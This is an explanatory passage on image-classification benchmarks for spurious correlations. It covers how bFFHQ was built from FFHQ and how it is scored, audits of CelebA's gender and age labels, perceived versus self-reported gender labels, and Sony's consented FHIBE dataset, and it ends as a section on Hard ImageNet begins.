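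## bFFHQ: a face collection resampled so that gender predicts age

In the training images of bFFHQ, short for "biased FFHQ", the spurious cue almost always predicts the class, unlike style in PACS, which barely does. The task is to label unaltered photographs of faces "young" or "old", and the spurious cue is gender. Almost all the young people in the training images are women and almost all the old people are men, so a classifier can do well there by telling women from men. The test images also include young men and old women, for whom this rule fails. Age and gender together define four groups.

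### From FFHQ to bFFHQ

The source collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), contains 70,000 portraits at 1024 × 1024 pixels. The chip company NVIDIA released it in 2019 to test generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce new images that resemble their training images. Its researchers downloaded images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, kept those with licences that allow reuse, and cropped the faces automatically. Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers then removed statues, paintings and photographs of photographs. NVIDIA warns that the collection inherits all the biases of Flickr. Generative adversarial networks can learn without labels, and NVIDIA supplied none for age or gender. Its data file lists details such as the photographer, licence, upload date and positions of 68 points on each face.

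Researchers mostly from the Korean university KAIST turned FFHQ into a test of spurious correlations in 2021. Kim, Lee and Choo (2021) introduced bFFHQ in *BiaSwap*, and all three also worked on Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, which made it widely known. According to the *Supplementary material for BiaSwap*, the team defined "young" as aged 10 to 29 and "old" as aged 40 to 59, left out everyone else, and picked mostly young women and old men for training.

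The two papers did not use the same mixture. In BiaSwap, 1% of the training images are bias-conflicting, meaning that they show young men or old women. Lee and colleagues used 0.5%. Kakao Enterprise, where several of them worked, offers only the 0.5% version for download, although its page describes it as the dataset from BiaSwap. An and colleagues (2022), in *A2*, give the clearest account of the released files:

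| Split | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 19,104 | 96 |
| Validation | 995 | 5 |
| Test | 500 | 500 |

The validation row follows from their statement that this split has 1,000 images in the same proportions as the training set. The BiaSwap supplement describes 2,000 evaluation images balanced by age and gender, which doesn't match the released test set.

Neither team documented where the labels came from. The supplement lists head pose, gender, age, moustache, glasses and emotion as though they came with FFHQ, and Lee and colleagues call the collection "annotated", but NVIDIA's files contain none of these attributes. One likely source is the *FFHQ Aging Dataset* (2020), which gives a gender and one of ten age groups for every face, collected through the crowd-work platform Appen. The other is a file described in *FFHQ Dataset* (Harvey, 2023), which lists age,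 gender, emotion, head pose, smile and facial hair. The supplement's list looks more like this second file because it includes emotion and moustaches, but that is weak evidence. In either case, a person or a program judged age and gender without asking the people pictured, so both labels are perceived attributes. Labelling mistakes do the most harm in small groups, such as the 96 bias-conflicting training images.

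### Testing only on young men and old women

With two classes, half of a balanced test set is bias-aligned, and Lee and colleagues considered a score on such a set inflated. They removed the bias-aligned images and reported accuracy on the bias-conflicting ones alone. These are their results, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Training method | Accuracy on bias-conflicting images (%) |
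|---|---|
| HEX | 52.83 ± 0.90 |
| Ordinary training | 56.87 ± 2.69 |
| EnD | 56.87 ± 1.42 |
| ReBias | 59.46 ± 0.64 |
| LfF | 62.2 ± 1.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 63.87 ± 0.31 |

HEX and ReBias are designed for texture cues, which may be why they help little here. EnD uses the gender labels during training but still does no better than ordinary training.

LfF, the method from *Learning from Failure* by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. One of them uses a loss that favours images it already finds easy, which makes it rely on the cue. The other gives each image a weight

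$$W = \frac{\ell_b}{\ell_b + \ell_i}$$

where ℓ_b is the loss of the network that relies on the cue, and ℓ_i is the loss of the network being corrected. Suppose a young man produces a loss of 3 in the biased network and 1 in the other. His weight is 0.75. A young woman with losses of 0.01 and 0.09 has a weight of 0.1. The 96 rare images thus count for much more than their number, but there are still only 96 of them, and a network can memorise them.

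Lee and colleagues tried to get around this shortage. They kept the weights but split the model into two branches, one for age features and one for gender features. After 10,000 training steps, they began to combine the age features of one face with the gender features of another. Since nearly all the faces are young women or old men, a random pairing often combines a young woman's age features with an old man's gender features. The network then trains on features like those of a young man without needing a photograph of one.

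It is less certain that the two branches separated age from gender. The branch intended for the cue predicted colour with 98.07% accuracy on Colored MNIST, but on bFFHQ it predicted gender with 49.00% accuracy, which is about chance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation remains difficult, especially for attributes as entangled as age and gender. The seven-point gain over ordinary training may be partly due to other effects of mixing features.

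A classifier that used only gender would score 0% on these images, so the ordinary network must be using a good deal of information about age to reach 56.87%, even though that score is close to the 50% expected from guessing. This information often, though far from always, outweighs the gender cue. Lee and colleagues give no score for the same network trained on equal numbers from all four groups, so it is hard to say how much of the 43% error comes from the gender cue and how much from the difficulty of judging age.

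The test is also small. If its 500 bias-conflicting images are a random sample of such faces, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The deviations in the table reflect only differences between training runs, not this uncertainty. Comparing methods on the same images removes some of it, but the 1.67-point gap between LfF and the method of Lee and colleagues is about eight faces.

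### What the missing images would have shown

As with the cows and camels, a purely bias-conflicting test would reward a classifier for having the cue backwards. None of the methods goes that far, but some give up a lot of accuracy on the ordinary cases. Kim and colleagues reported both halves, after training with 1% bias-conflicting images:

| Training method | Bias-aligned (%) | Bias-conflicting (%) | Average of the two (%) |
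|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.60 | 51.03 | 74.8 |
| ReBias | 98.09 | 53.66 | 75.9 |
| LfF | 59.85 | 55.61 | 57.7 |
| BiaSwap | 99.13 | 58.87 | 79.0 |

Compared with ordinary training, LfF gained 4.6 points on young men and old women but lost 38.8 points on young women and old men. It scores higher on the test that Lee and colleagues chose, but would score 17 points lower on a balanced test. Kim and colleagues suggest that the network underfits the bias-aligned images because their weights are so low.

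BiaSwap avoids the loss by adding images to the training set. It uses a biased classifier to guess which training images are bias-conflicting and to find the regions that the classifier relies on. It then transfers the look of those regions from a bias-conflicting face to a bias-aligned one, which can turn a young woman into a young man with the same sunglasses and smile. The guesses are rough, with a precision of 65.52% and a recall of 70.62% on bFFHQ, each averaged over bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images.

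Reporting both accuracies doesn't remove all confusion. The paper gives BiaSwap's accuracy as 58.87% on bias-conflicting images and 78.98% on a balanced set. The supplement lists the same 58.87% under the heading "unbiased", which elsewhere means balanced. Anyone who took the number from the supplement would understate the method's balanced accuracy by about 20 points.

### One benchmark, many scores

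Later studies changed the training mixture again. An and colleagues made a version with only two bias-conflicting images, one per class. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, used shares of 0%, 1% and 5%. Here is how ordinary training did in three of the studies, each with a ResNet-18:

| Study | Bias-conflicting share in training | Test images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 0% | bias-conflicting | 37.96 |
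| Lee and colleagues | 0.5% | bias-conflicting | 56.87 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1% | bias-conflicting | 51.03 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1% | balanced | 74.86 |
| Seo and colleagues | 1% | bias-conflicting | 54.54 |
| Seo and colleagues | 5% | bias-conflicting | 76.88 |

In Seo and colleagues' study, raising the share of exceptions in the training set from 0% to 5% adds 39 points, several times what any method in the 2021 comparisons gained. Kim and colleagues' results differ by 24 points between a balanced and a bias-conflicting test set. Neither effect explains why Lee and colleagues' network did better with 0.5% exceptions than the networks of Kim's and Seo's teams did with 1%, when training on half as many exceptions should have made it do worse. One difference is that Kim and colleagues shrank the faces to 128 × 128 pixels, while the other two teams used 224 × 224.

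Another likely cause is the moment at which each team stopped the clock. Researchers save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and report the score of one of them. According to Seo and colleagues, several earlier studies, including that of Lee and colleagues, picked the checkpoint that did best on the bias-conflicting test images themselves. That gives the final score an advantage that no developer would have in practice. Seo and colleagues measured it by training each method with 1% bias-conflicting images and choosing the checkpoint in both ways:

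| Training method | Checkpoint chosen on validation images (%) | Checkpoint chosen on bias-conflicting test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.54 | 58.76 |
| LfF | 54.64 | 65.72 |
| Lee and colleagues | 51.48 | 63.48 |
| SelecMix | 62.76 | 73.56 |

All the scores are for bias-conflicting images. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set adds 4 points to ordinary training and 11 or 12 to the other three methods. With that choice (right-hand column), the method of Lee and colleagues beats ordinary training by nearly 5 points, but without it (left-hand column) the method loses by 3. So a good part of its published advantage may come from the choice of checkpoint. SelecMix, which blends pairs of training images, scores 73.56% on bias-conflicting faces but only 64.98% on bias-aligned ones.

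A validation set with the same mixture as the training set isn't a good guide for choosing a checkpoint. The released validation set has five bias-conflicting images in 1,000, so a network that gets all five wrong loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. Seo and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images for validation and ran into the same problem. They recommend choosing the checkpoint on a validation set with a weaker correlation between gender and age, which their method can supply.

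That method, BiasEdit, uses an image-captioning model to list what appears in each face and a statistical test to pick the word most strongly associated with each class. An image editor then follows instructions such as turning a young woman into a young man and changing nothing else. With no bias-conflicting photographs in the training set, this raised accuracy on young men and old women from 37.96% to 62.46%, while accuracy on the bias-aligned faces stayed at 98.93%. When 1% of the training photographs were bias-conflicting, accuracy on young men and old women reached 69.40%.

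### Results with a pretrained model

Networks pretrained on web images do much better. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, used a large version of CLIP, the image-and-text model that also did well on PACS. They left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its features for each face. They also tested their own method, which searches for pairs of images that CLIP places close together although they belong to different classes. Such pairs usually share the cue, as a young man and an old man do. The method learns to separate these pairs and uses no information about what the cue is.

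They report worst-group accuracy:

| Bias-conflicting share in training | Simple classifier on CLIP features (%) | Method of Mertia and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78.00 | 84.00 |
| 1% | 82.80 | 86.67 |
| 2% | 87.60 | 90.67 |
| 5% | 92.00 | 95.87 |

The simple classifier at 5% beats the new method at 2%, so the training mixture again matters more than the method. The scores also aren't directly comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, because they come from a stronger model and cover only the worst group, not young men and old women together. Every worst-group score that Mertia and colleagues give for a single run is a multiple of 0.4%, which fits a group of 250 images. If the worst group is one of the two bias-conflicting groups, its score can't exceed the accuracy on both combined, so 78.00% understates the improvement over 2021.

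The correlation in bFFHQ still hurts a classifier built on CLIP. When 0.5% of the training images went against the correlation, the classifier's overall accuracy on the balanced test set was 90.80%. If the four groups are equal in size and the worst has an accuracy of 78.00%, the other three average about 95%.

CLIP did far worse without any training on bFFHQ. When Mertia and colleagues used it to compare each face with written descriptions of the two classes, its overall accuracy was 70.70% and its worst-group accuracy was 37.60%. The training set's mixture of young women and old men can't have caused this, since CLIP wasn't trained on it. CLIP may have learned a similar association from web data. The low scores may also come from a difference in what counts as old. bFFHQ labels a person of 42 as old, and people who write captions for photographs often would not. A low worst-group score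 can therefore reflect an unusual class boundary as well as a spurious cue.

SEM, a 2026 method that adjusts only CLIP's representation of the descriptions, closes some of the gap without using training images. It reached 88.40% in the worst group, the best result in the comparison at the 0.5% mixture. This was slightly ahead of the 88.00% that Mertia and colleagues got by combining written descriptions with their own method, which uses the 19,200 training faces.

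### What resampling controls

By choosing which photographs to keep, the builders of bFFHQ set the strength of one correlation exactly, as far as the labels are right. They can also vary it while the faces remain real, which neither a pasted background nor a painted digit allows. The mutual information between age and gender measures the strength. It is the amount by which knowing a person's gender reduces the uncertainty about their class:

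$$\mathrm{MI}(\text{age};\text{gender}) = H(\text{age}) - H(\text{age}\mid\text{gender})$$

H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely classes and 0 when the class is certain. If there are equal numbers of young and old people and the bias-conflicting images are split evenly between them, gender provides 0.95 bits of information about age when those images make up 0.5% of the data, 0.92 bits at 1% and 0.71 bits at 5%. It provides none in the balanced test set.

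Features that accompany gender also predict age in bFFHQ. Seo and colleagues used the same quantity to rank the words that their program found in the training faces. The top three were "woman", "hair" and "dress" for the young class, and "man", "suit" and "tie" for the old class. The builders did not select for ties, but by choosing old men they made a tie a good predictor of age. A network that appears to rely on gender may be relying on ties, beards or make-up, and the benchmark's score is the same in each case. A developer who edits faces so that gender no longer predicts age therefore has to decide whether to remove ties too.

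The bias-conflicting test images at least penalise reliance on cues that accompany gender, such as beards. Both a beard and being male suggest "old", so a network that relies on either will misclassify a bearded young man. Cues that accompany age, such as grey hair and reading glasses, suggest "old" in training and correctly do so for old women in the test. A network that used only grey hair and glasses to classify age would benefit, although many people under 30 wear glasses.

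There is some evidence that glasses mislead networks on bFFHQ. Seo and colleagues also ran B2T, a program that collects words describing the images a classifier gets wrong. For young faces it returned "glasses" at shares of 0% and 1%, and "man" and "beard" at 5%. The lists are noisy, and at 0% they also include "long day", but a network that had learned to associate glasses with age would be expected to misclassify young people who wear them. bFFHQ has no groups for glasses, so its usual scores don't measure the size of this effect.

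It is also hard to separate the cue from the core feature. Age is the time since birth, and nothing visible in a portrait defines that. Wrinkles indicate age better than glasses do, and grey hair is somewhere in between. The age labels in bFFHQ almost certainly came from appearance, so anything that influenced the person or program assigning them can look like a core feature.

bFFHQ classes people aged 10 to 29 as young and people aged 40 to 59 as old, and leaves out everyone else. Leaving out people in their thirties is useful because an age label then has to be wrong by more than ten years to put a face in the opposite class. But it also removes the faces that are hardest to classify, so a score on bFFHQ is a poor guide to how well a program would handle customers of 35. Difficulty also varies within the young class. A boy of 11 counts the same as a bearded man of 28, but he is probably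 easier to classify because he has few of the features that link men with old age in the training set.

bFFHQ has only one version, in which most training images show young women or old men. A second version with mostly young men and old women in training would help to interpret the scores. Make-up, for example, may hide signs of age and make older women harder for any classifier to judge, whatever its training data. If classifiers still did worst on old women after training on the reversed version, the original correlation between gender and age could not be the cause.

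### Consent and deleted photographs

Harvey, who runs the website Exposing.ai, traced the 70,000 faces in FFHQ to 67,646 photographs from 14,522 Flickr accounts, and found that NVIDIA had explicit consent from neither the photographers nor the people they photographed. NVIDIA says it included only pictures that, to the best of its knowledge, their authors intended for free use and redistribution. The licences permit reuse, though some require credit and some exclude commercial use. But the photographer grants the licence, and the person in the picture may not know about it. Some of the people in FFHQ are children, and bFFHQ also includes children because its young class begins at age 10.

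Harvey checked the FFHQ photographs against Flickr in 2019 and found that 3,262 had been deleted or made private. By August 2023 the number was 7,734, or 11.4%. All of them were still in FFHQ, because NVIDIA distributes its own copies of the images. An owner who wants a picture removed from the dataset must delete it from Flickr, make it private, change its licence or tag it "no_cv", and then write to NVIDIA.

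Even a successful request would not affect bFFHQ, which Kakao Enterprise distributes as a separate download. If its photographs have disappeared from Flickr at the same rate as the rest of FFHQ, owners have withdrawn about 2,200 of the 19,200 training images and 57 of the 500 bias-conflicting test images. Removing these would respect the owners' wishes but change the test set, so new scores would no longer be strictly comparable with old ones. Losing about 11 of the 96 bias-conflicting training images would also matter, because the results depend strongly on how many there are.

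NVIDIA now says that nobody should use FFHQ to develop facial recognition. Harvey dates this warning to March 2022, after both bFFHQ papers had appeared. The warning doesn't clearly cover bFFHQ, because sorting faces by age is different from identifying people. Harvey goes further and recommends that conferences reject work that uses FFHQ for gender estimation or other remote biometric purposes, and consider excluding the dataset altogether because nobody in it gave consent.

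## CelebA and FHIBE: how far labels of gender and age can be trusted

bFFHQ comes with no record of who judged the age and gender of its faces, so it is hard to say how many of its labels are wrong. CelebA also labels age and gender, and several teams have checked those labels by hand. Their results affect many published scores, since *Attention IoU* (2025) counts CelebA among the most widely used benchmarks for debiasing methods, which are meant to reduce reliance on spurious cues.

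### Blond hair and gender in CelebA

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each comes with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "Blond Hair", "Young" and "Male". Sagawa and colleagues turned the collection into a test by making hair colour the class and gender the spurious cue. Unlike the builders of bFFHQ, they did no resampling and kept the official split into training, validation and test images. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, give the size of each group:

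| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In the training set, women make up 94% of the blond people but only 52% of the others, and 24% of the women are blond compared with 2% of the men. A classifier given only a person's gender would be most accurate if it always predicted "not blond", which would be right 85% of the time. So gender can't substitute for the class here as it nearly can in bFFHQ, but it can affect the prediction when hair colour is ambiguous. If a man's hair could be either blond or light brown, the training data favour "not blond".

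Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but it classified only 41.1% of the blond men correctly, or 74 of the 180 in the test set. They also trained with group DRO, which minimises the worst-group loss instead of the average loss. This made no difference when the network trained long enough to fit every training image. After a single pass through the data, group DRO reached 88.3% on the worst group, and average accuracy fell to 91.8%.

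Some of the errors on blond men may be due to hair length rather than gender. *Attention IoU* mentions earlier studies that found unlabelled biases in CelebA, such as hair length and the amount of visible hair. If the blond women in the training set mostly have long hair, a network may have learned to detect a large blond area, which short-haired men lack.

### What the auditors found

CelebA's creators wrote only that a professional labelling company assigned the attributes. They published no instructions or estimate of accuracy. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) adds that little is known about how the company settled ambiguous cases.

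*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed audit. Two annotators independently relabeled 1,000 random images for all 40 attributes. The team also searched for duplicates (differently edited copies of the same face photograph) and counted how often the original CelebA labels conflicted within 5,068 such pairs. For each of the 12 attributes on which the two annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time, the team sampled at least 500 images with each original label and decided the correct label by consensus.

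| Attribute | Disagreements between new annotators (of 1,000) | Conflicts between duplicates (of 5,068) | "Yes" labels that were wrong | "No" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.18% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.41% |
| Blond Hair | 101 | 112 | not audited | not audited |
| Young | 169 | 190 | not audited | not audited |

"Blond Hair" and "Young" missed the 95% threshold, so they have no audited error rate. Many of these pictures may have no right answer, because there is no clear line between blond and brown hair and no agreed age at which someone stops being young. The new annotators disagreed about blond hair on one image in ten, while only one man in fifty is labeled blond.

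Conflicts between duplicates understate the number of errors, because a mistake made on both copies produces no conflict. This seems to happen with gender. About 4,490 of the images in the duplicate pairs have the label "Male". If 4.2% of those labels were wrong at random, about 190 pairs should conflict, but Wu and colleagues found 12. The company may have assigned gender once per celebrity, or different annotators may misjudge the same faces. The duplicates may also be easier to label than the other images.

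Other audits give more alarming totals, but these are harder to apply to the hair-colour task. Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand (2022), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, estimate that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. Each image has 40 labels, so an error rate of 1% per label would produce that total if the errors were independent and evenly spread. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022), a careful review of 100 random images found 15 with wrong labels, which would mean about 30,000 such images in the whole collection.

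Terhörst and colleagues (2020), in *MAAD-Face*, put the accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85%. Their evaluators checked 50 images labeled "yes" and 50 labeled "no" for each attribute, and this equal split exaggerates the error rate for rare attributes. For baldness, the audit by Wu and colleagues found that 43.4% of the "yes" labels and 0.41% of the "no" labels were wrong. An equal split would give an error rate of 22%, but only about 3% of the images in the duplicate pairs are labeled "yes" for baldness, so the overall error rate is 1.7%.

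Despite that low overall rate, more than four in ten of the people labeled bald in CelebA are not bald, which makes the label unreliable for studying bald people.

### Why errors collect in the rare group

Take 10,000 images of which 50 are truly bias-conflicting, and suppose that a labeller records the wrong cue for 1% of them at random. About 100 of the 9,950 bias-aligned images then enter the records as bias-conflicting. The labeller recognises nearly all of the 50 real ones, but they now make up only a third of their recorded group. In general, if a share *r* of the images is truly bias-conflicting and a share *e* of the cue labels is wrong, the truly conflicting share of the images recorded as conflicting is

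$$\frac{r(1-e)}{r(1-e)+(1-r)e}$$

| Truly conflicting share of the collection | *e* = 0.1% | *e* = 1% | *e* = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 83% | 33% | 11% |
| 5% | 98% | 84% | 56% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

A label error rate that hardly matters in a balanced collection can therefore make a rare group's labels unreliable. The same problem arises whenever benchmark builders search a large collection for unusual images, including those that a classifier gets wrong.

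CelebA's "blond men" group can include people who don't belong there because of errors in either the cue label, "Male", or the target label, "Blond Hair", which is the class the network has to predict. If 4.2% of the people labelled "Male" in the training set were women, that would be about 2,870 women. If 24% of them were blond, the same share as among the other women, they would make up half of the 1,387 "blond men". Similarly, if 1% of the dark-haired men were labelled "Blond Hair", that would add almost 670 people, again about half the group. These error rates are illustrations, and both calculations assume that errors are equally likely for everyone, which the duplicates give reason to doubt. Someone could settle the question for the test set in an afternoon by looking at the 180 images in this group.

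Among test images labelled as blond men, wrong gender labels can raise a classifier's score, while wrong hair labels can lower it. Suppose a classifier recognises blond hair on 90% of women and 40% of men. If 60 of the 180 images really show blond women, it scores 57% on this group instead of 40%. If 60 really show dark-haired men, it correctly answers "not blond" for nearly all of them, but those answers count as errors and the score drops to about 27%. Even a perfect classifier could then score only 67%.

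Group DRO's score of 88.3% suggests that the "blond" labels in the test set aren't nearly that bad. To reach that score, the network had to agree with the label on 159 of the 180 images. It may have learned to call borderline hair blond when the labellers did, but it could hardly have predicted random mistakes. The score isn't evidence that the gender labels are right, because any of these networks could easily recognise a woman's hair as blond even if she was recorded as a man.

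Resampling changes the problem. Suppose that the builders start from a pool in which half of the images are truly bias-conflicting, 1% of the cue labels are wrong, and they select a training set in which 0.5% of the images are recorded as conflicting. The small group is then almost clean, with 99% of its images in the right place. The large group isn't, because 1% of the images recorded as bias-aligned are really exceptions. The true share of exceptions is

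$$0.005 \times 0.99 + 0.995 \times 0.01 \approx 1.5\%$$

which is three times the nominal share. In a set the size of bFFHQ's training data, about 190 unrecorded exceptions would join the 96 recorded ones. FFHQ is unlikely to be exactly balanced by age and gender, so the true number could be higher or lower, but scores on bFFHQ rise steeply with the share of exceptions and an unnoticed tripling would matter.

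Here too, the effect of an error depends on which label is wrong. If a young man is recorded as a woman, his class label is still "young", so his image is a real exception and helps the network learn that men can be young. If he is instead recorded as old, he counts as an ordinary old man, and his image strengthens the network's association between men and old age.

All of these calculations assume that labelling errors are random, but real errors are not. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, wrong "Male" labels were over twenty times as common as wrong "not Male" labels. Labellers are also likely to mislabel people who look unusual for their gender, and a benchmark of exceptions may contain many such people. If long-haired blond men are labelled as women, the remaining blond men are those with short hair and beards, and the test no longer covers blond men in general.

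Inexact cue labels do less harm in training than in testing. Sagawa and colleagues repeated group DRO, replacing the gender label with "Wearing Lipstick" and four attributes meant as distractions, such as "Smiling" and "Oval Face". Worst-group accuracy over the original gender groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the real gender label and 37.8% for ordinary training. Lipstick is a poor substitute for gender, yet it preserved most of the gain. These scores still depended on the "Male" label in the test set.

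### How other projects labelled people

Later projects that added gender and age labels to existing photographs took more care over the procedure. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) examined the 2,832 categories of people in the full ImageNet collection, such as "beekeeper" and "gymnast". They marked 1,593 for removal as potentially offensive and judged only 158 of the rest easy enough to picture. They also decided that only three of the characteristics protected by US anti-discrimination law can be seen in a photograph: skin colour, gender and age.

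Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an image with the definition of its category and picked out everyone who looked like a member. They then ticked a perceived gender (male, female or unsure), one of three skin tones and one of four age bands. To check the workers, Yang and colleagues mixed in questions with known answers and scored each response by the overlap between the boxes the worker ticked, *A*, and the right ones, *G*:

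$$\mathrm{IOU} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|}$$

The team discarded the answers of workers whose average score was below 0.5, which is a lenient rule for gender. If a worker mistakes a light-skinned adult woman for a man, the worker's answer and the right answer share two of the four boxes ticked in either, which gives a score of exactly 0.5. A worker who made only that mistake, but made it on every picture of a single person, would have passed. The team also collected at least two responses per image and accepted a label only when at least two workers, and at least half of those who answered, agreed on it.

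Requiring agreement removes most independent errors. If three workers each err 1% of the time, the majority is wrong in only 0.03% of cases, and the rare group in the 10,000-image example would be 94% correct instead of 33%. But it doesn't remove errors that come from an assumption the workers share. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace*, a collection of 108,501 faces, by asking three workers about each face and keeping the answers that at least two gave. They then trained a model on these labels and rechecked by hand the faces where the model and the label differed. If most workers mistake women with very short hair for men, the model learns the same mistake, so its predictions match the wrong labels and those faces are not rechecked.

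MIAP, a set of new labels for 100,000 photographs in Google's Open Images collection, has annotation instructions that address such assumptions directly. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*. In the original Open Images procedure, a program proposed labels such as "man", "woman" or "girl" for each picture, and annotators then drew boxes around the people who fitted the most specific ones. People who didn't fit those labels often got no box. In one wedding photograph the bride had a box but the groom didn't, and in a military picture the woman in uniform had none. The MIAP annotators drew boxes around everyone and found people without an original box in about 30% of the images.

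For each person, annotators chose "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". Their guidelines stated that no single aspect of appearance defines gender expression, that someone may present as masculine while wearing jewellery, and that norms differ between cultures. The example pictures included women with short hair. For age, the choices were young, middle, older or unknown, and annotators who hesitated between two bands had to pick the older one.

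Annotators chose "unknown" for the gender of 40% of the 454,331 people and for the age of 40%, with some overlap between the two groups. CelebA's yes-or-no format forces a guess in such cases. But dropping the unknowns introduces selection bias, because the people who remain are those whose gender and age are easy to see.

Schumann and colleagues don't report how often two annotators gave the same answer, and a consensus rule like the one for ImageNet doesn't measure this. As a rough guide, the two annotators in the CelebA audit agreed on 97.7% of the images for "Male" and 83.1% for "Young". Those images are close-ups of celebrities, and agreement is probably lower for small figures in a street scene.

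### Is perceived gender the right label?

Nobody can read gender identity from a photograph, which shows only how someone looks on one occasion, so Schumann and colleagues left out a "non-binary" label. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) object more broadly to researchers guessing the gender or race of people in pictures. Such guesses can reinforce stereotypes, hurt the people they misdescribe and undermine any analysis that relies on them.

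Labels of apparent gender still suit tests of spurious correlations, because an image classifier has only the pixels. If it predicts "not blond" more often for people who look like men, the cue is looking like a man. If its predictions for a woman with cropped hair resemble its predictions for men, self-reported labels would still count her among the women. This would shrink the measured gap between the groups, even though the network relied on the cue as much as before.

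The reply doesn't apply to fairness, because whether a product works as well for women as for men is a question about the people themselves. Perceived labels can hide a failure. Suppose a gender classifier and a human annotator both take long-haired men for women. An audit based on the annotator's labels would count all those answers as correct. *Data Cards*, a 2022 proposal for documenting datasets, includes a card for MIAP that warns that the labels will sometimes differ from a person's own account, but recommends them for a simplified overall view of how performance varies with gender presentation. This use is reasonable if the differences are few and unrelated to the model's errors.

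Age is simpler than gender because a date of birth determines it. But the age labels in CelebA and MIAP record only how old a person looks, so a 42-year-old who looks 30 will probably be labelled young in CelebA. Such labels may be right for testing whether a network can judge apparent age, but checking whether a shop's age estimator treats customers correctly requires their real ages.

### FHIBE: asking the people in the pictures

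Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI described the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature* in November 2025. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 adults in 81 countries and areas. Participants agreed to this use of their photographs, were paid, and reported their own age in years, ancestry and pronouns. The team asked for pronouns because people usually share these in public, whereas gender identity can be sensitive. Participants could submit existing pictures of themselves, so some of the photographs date back to 2011.

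FHIBE participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony promises to replace withdrawn images as far as possible. People pictured in FFHQ, by contrast, may find their portraits still circulating years after deleting them from Flickr. The FHIBE team also used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as licence plates.

The self-reported labels exposed errors that perceived labels can hide. When Xiang and colleagues used CLIP to match pictures with phrases about gender, it made the fewest mistakes on people with stereotypical hairstyles and often misclassified men with long hair as women. It also matched 69% of the people who use "he" with a gender-neutral description, compared with 38% of those who use "she".

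FHIBE also has detailed labels for features such as surroundings, hair and pose, and these helped the team find out which feature caused a difference between groups. One face detector did worse on men, partly because more of them were bald. Face verification programs, which decide whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more from picture to picture. On FHIBE, programs that find people in a scene did better on people with darker skin, but on FACET, an earlier benchmark, they did better on people with lighter skin. For one such program, the difference on FHIBE disappeared among images in which most of the body was visible. Few such details have reliable labels in CelebA, so a gap caused by hair length or pose would look like a gap between men and women.

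In one experiment, researchers masked the people in the photographs and used CLIP to classify each scene as indoors or outdoors. Masking raised accuracy on indoor scenes and lowered it on outdoor ones, so CLIP apparently uses the presence of a person as a spurious cue that a scene is outdoors. The effect was strongest for people of African ancestry.

Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal work and a data platform, or roughly $74 for each image in the final set. These figures exclude the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. The project lost 5,855 images to problems with consent or copyright forms alone.

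FHIBE's self-reported labels can also be wrong. Higher payments for people who were hard to recruit gave others a reason to submit pictures of strangers. After removing 3,848 suspicious images, the team searched the web for 400 randomly chosen remaining participants and found pictures of 14, which suggests a problem with about 3.5% of them. If someone else submitted the picture, the age and pronouns are not self-reported. The removed images showed older and lighter-skinned people more often than the rest, so the errors weren't random. Vendors had instructions not to check pronouns, because appearance can't confirm them, so false entries are hard to catch.

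Labels of visible attributes can be uncertain too. When three vendors labelled the same 70 images, they agreed on about 70% of the attribute labels. FHIBE's photographs are less varied than those in collections taken from the web. Most people stand near the centre of the frame and close to the camera, which probably explains why many models scored higher on FHIBE than on older benchmarks.

FHIBE could not replace CelebA or bFFHQ in its current form. It is meant for evaluation and has no large training set in which a researcher could correlate gender with another attribute. Dividing it by pronoun, age, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. Since 85% of its photographs come from Africa, Asia and Oceania, it probably contains very few blond men.

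## Hard ImageNet: fifteen classes whose strongest features are not the object

The tests based on bFFHQ and CelebA measure reliance on gender, a cue that researchers chose in advance. Hard ImageNet's creators instead checked which visual patterns a trained network used for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and kept the fifteen for which none of the five most important patterns was part of the object. These are dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. The pictures are ordinary ImageNet photographs with an added outline of the object.

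### How a network and crowdworkers picked the classes

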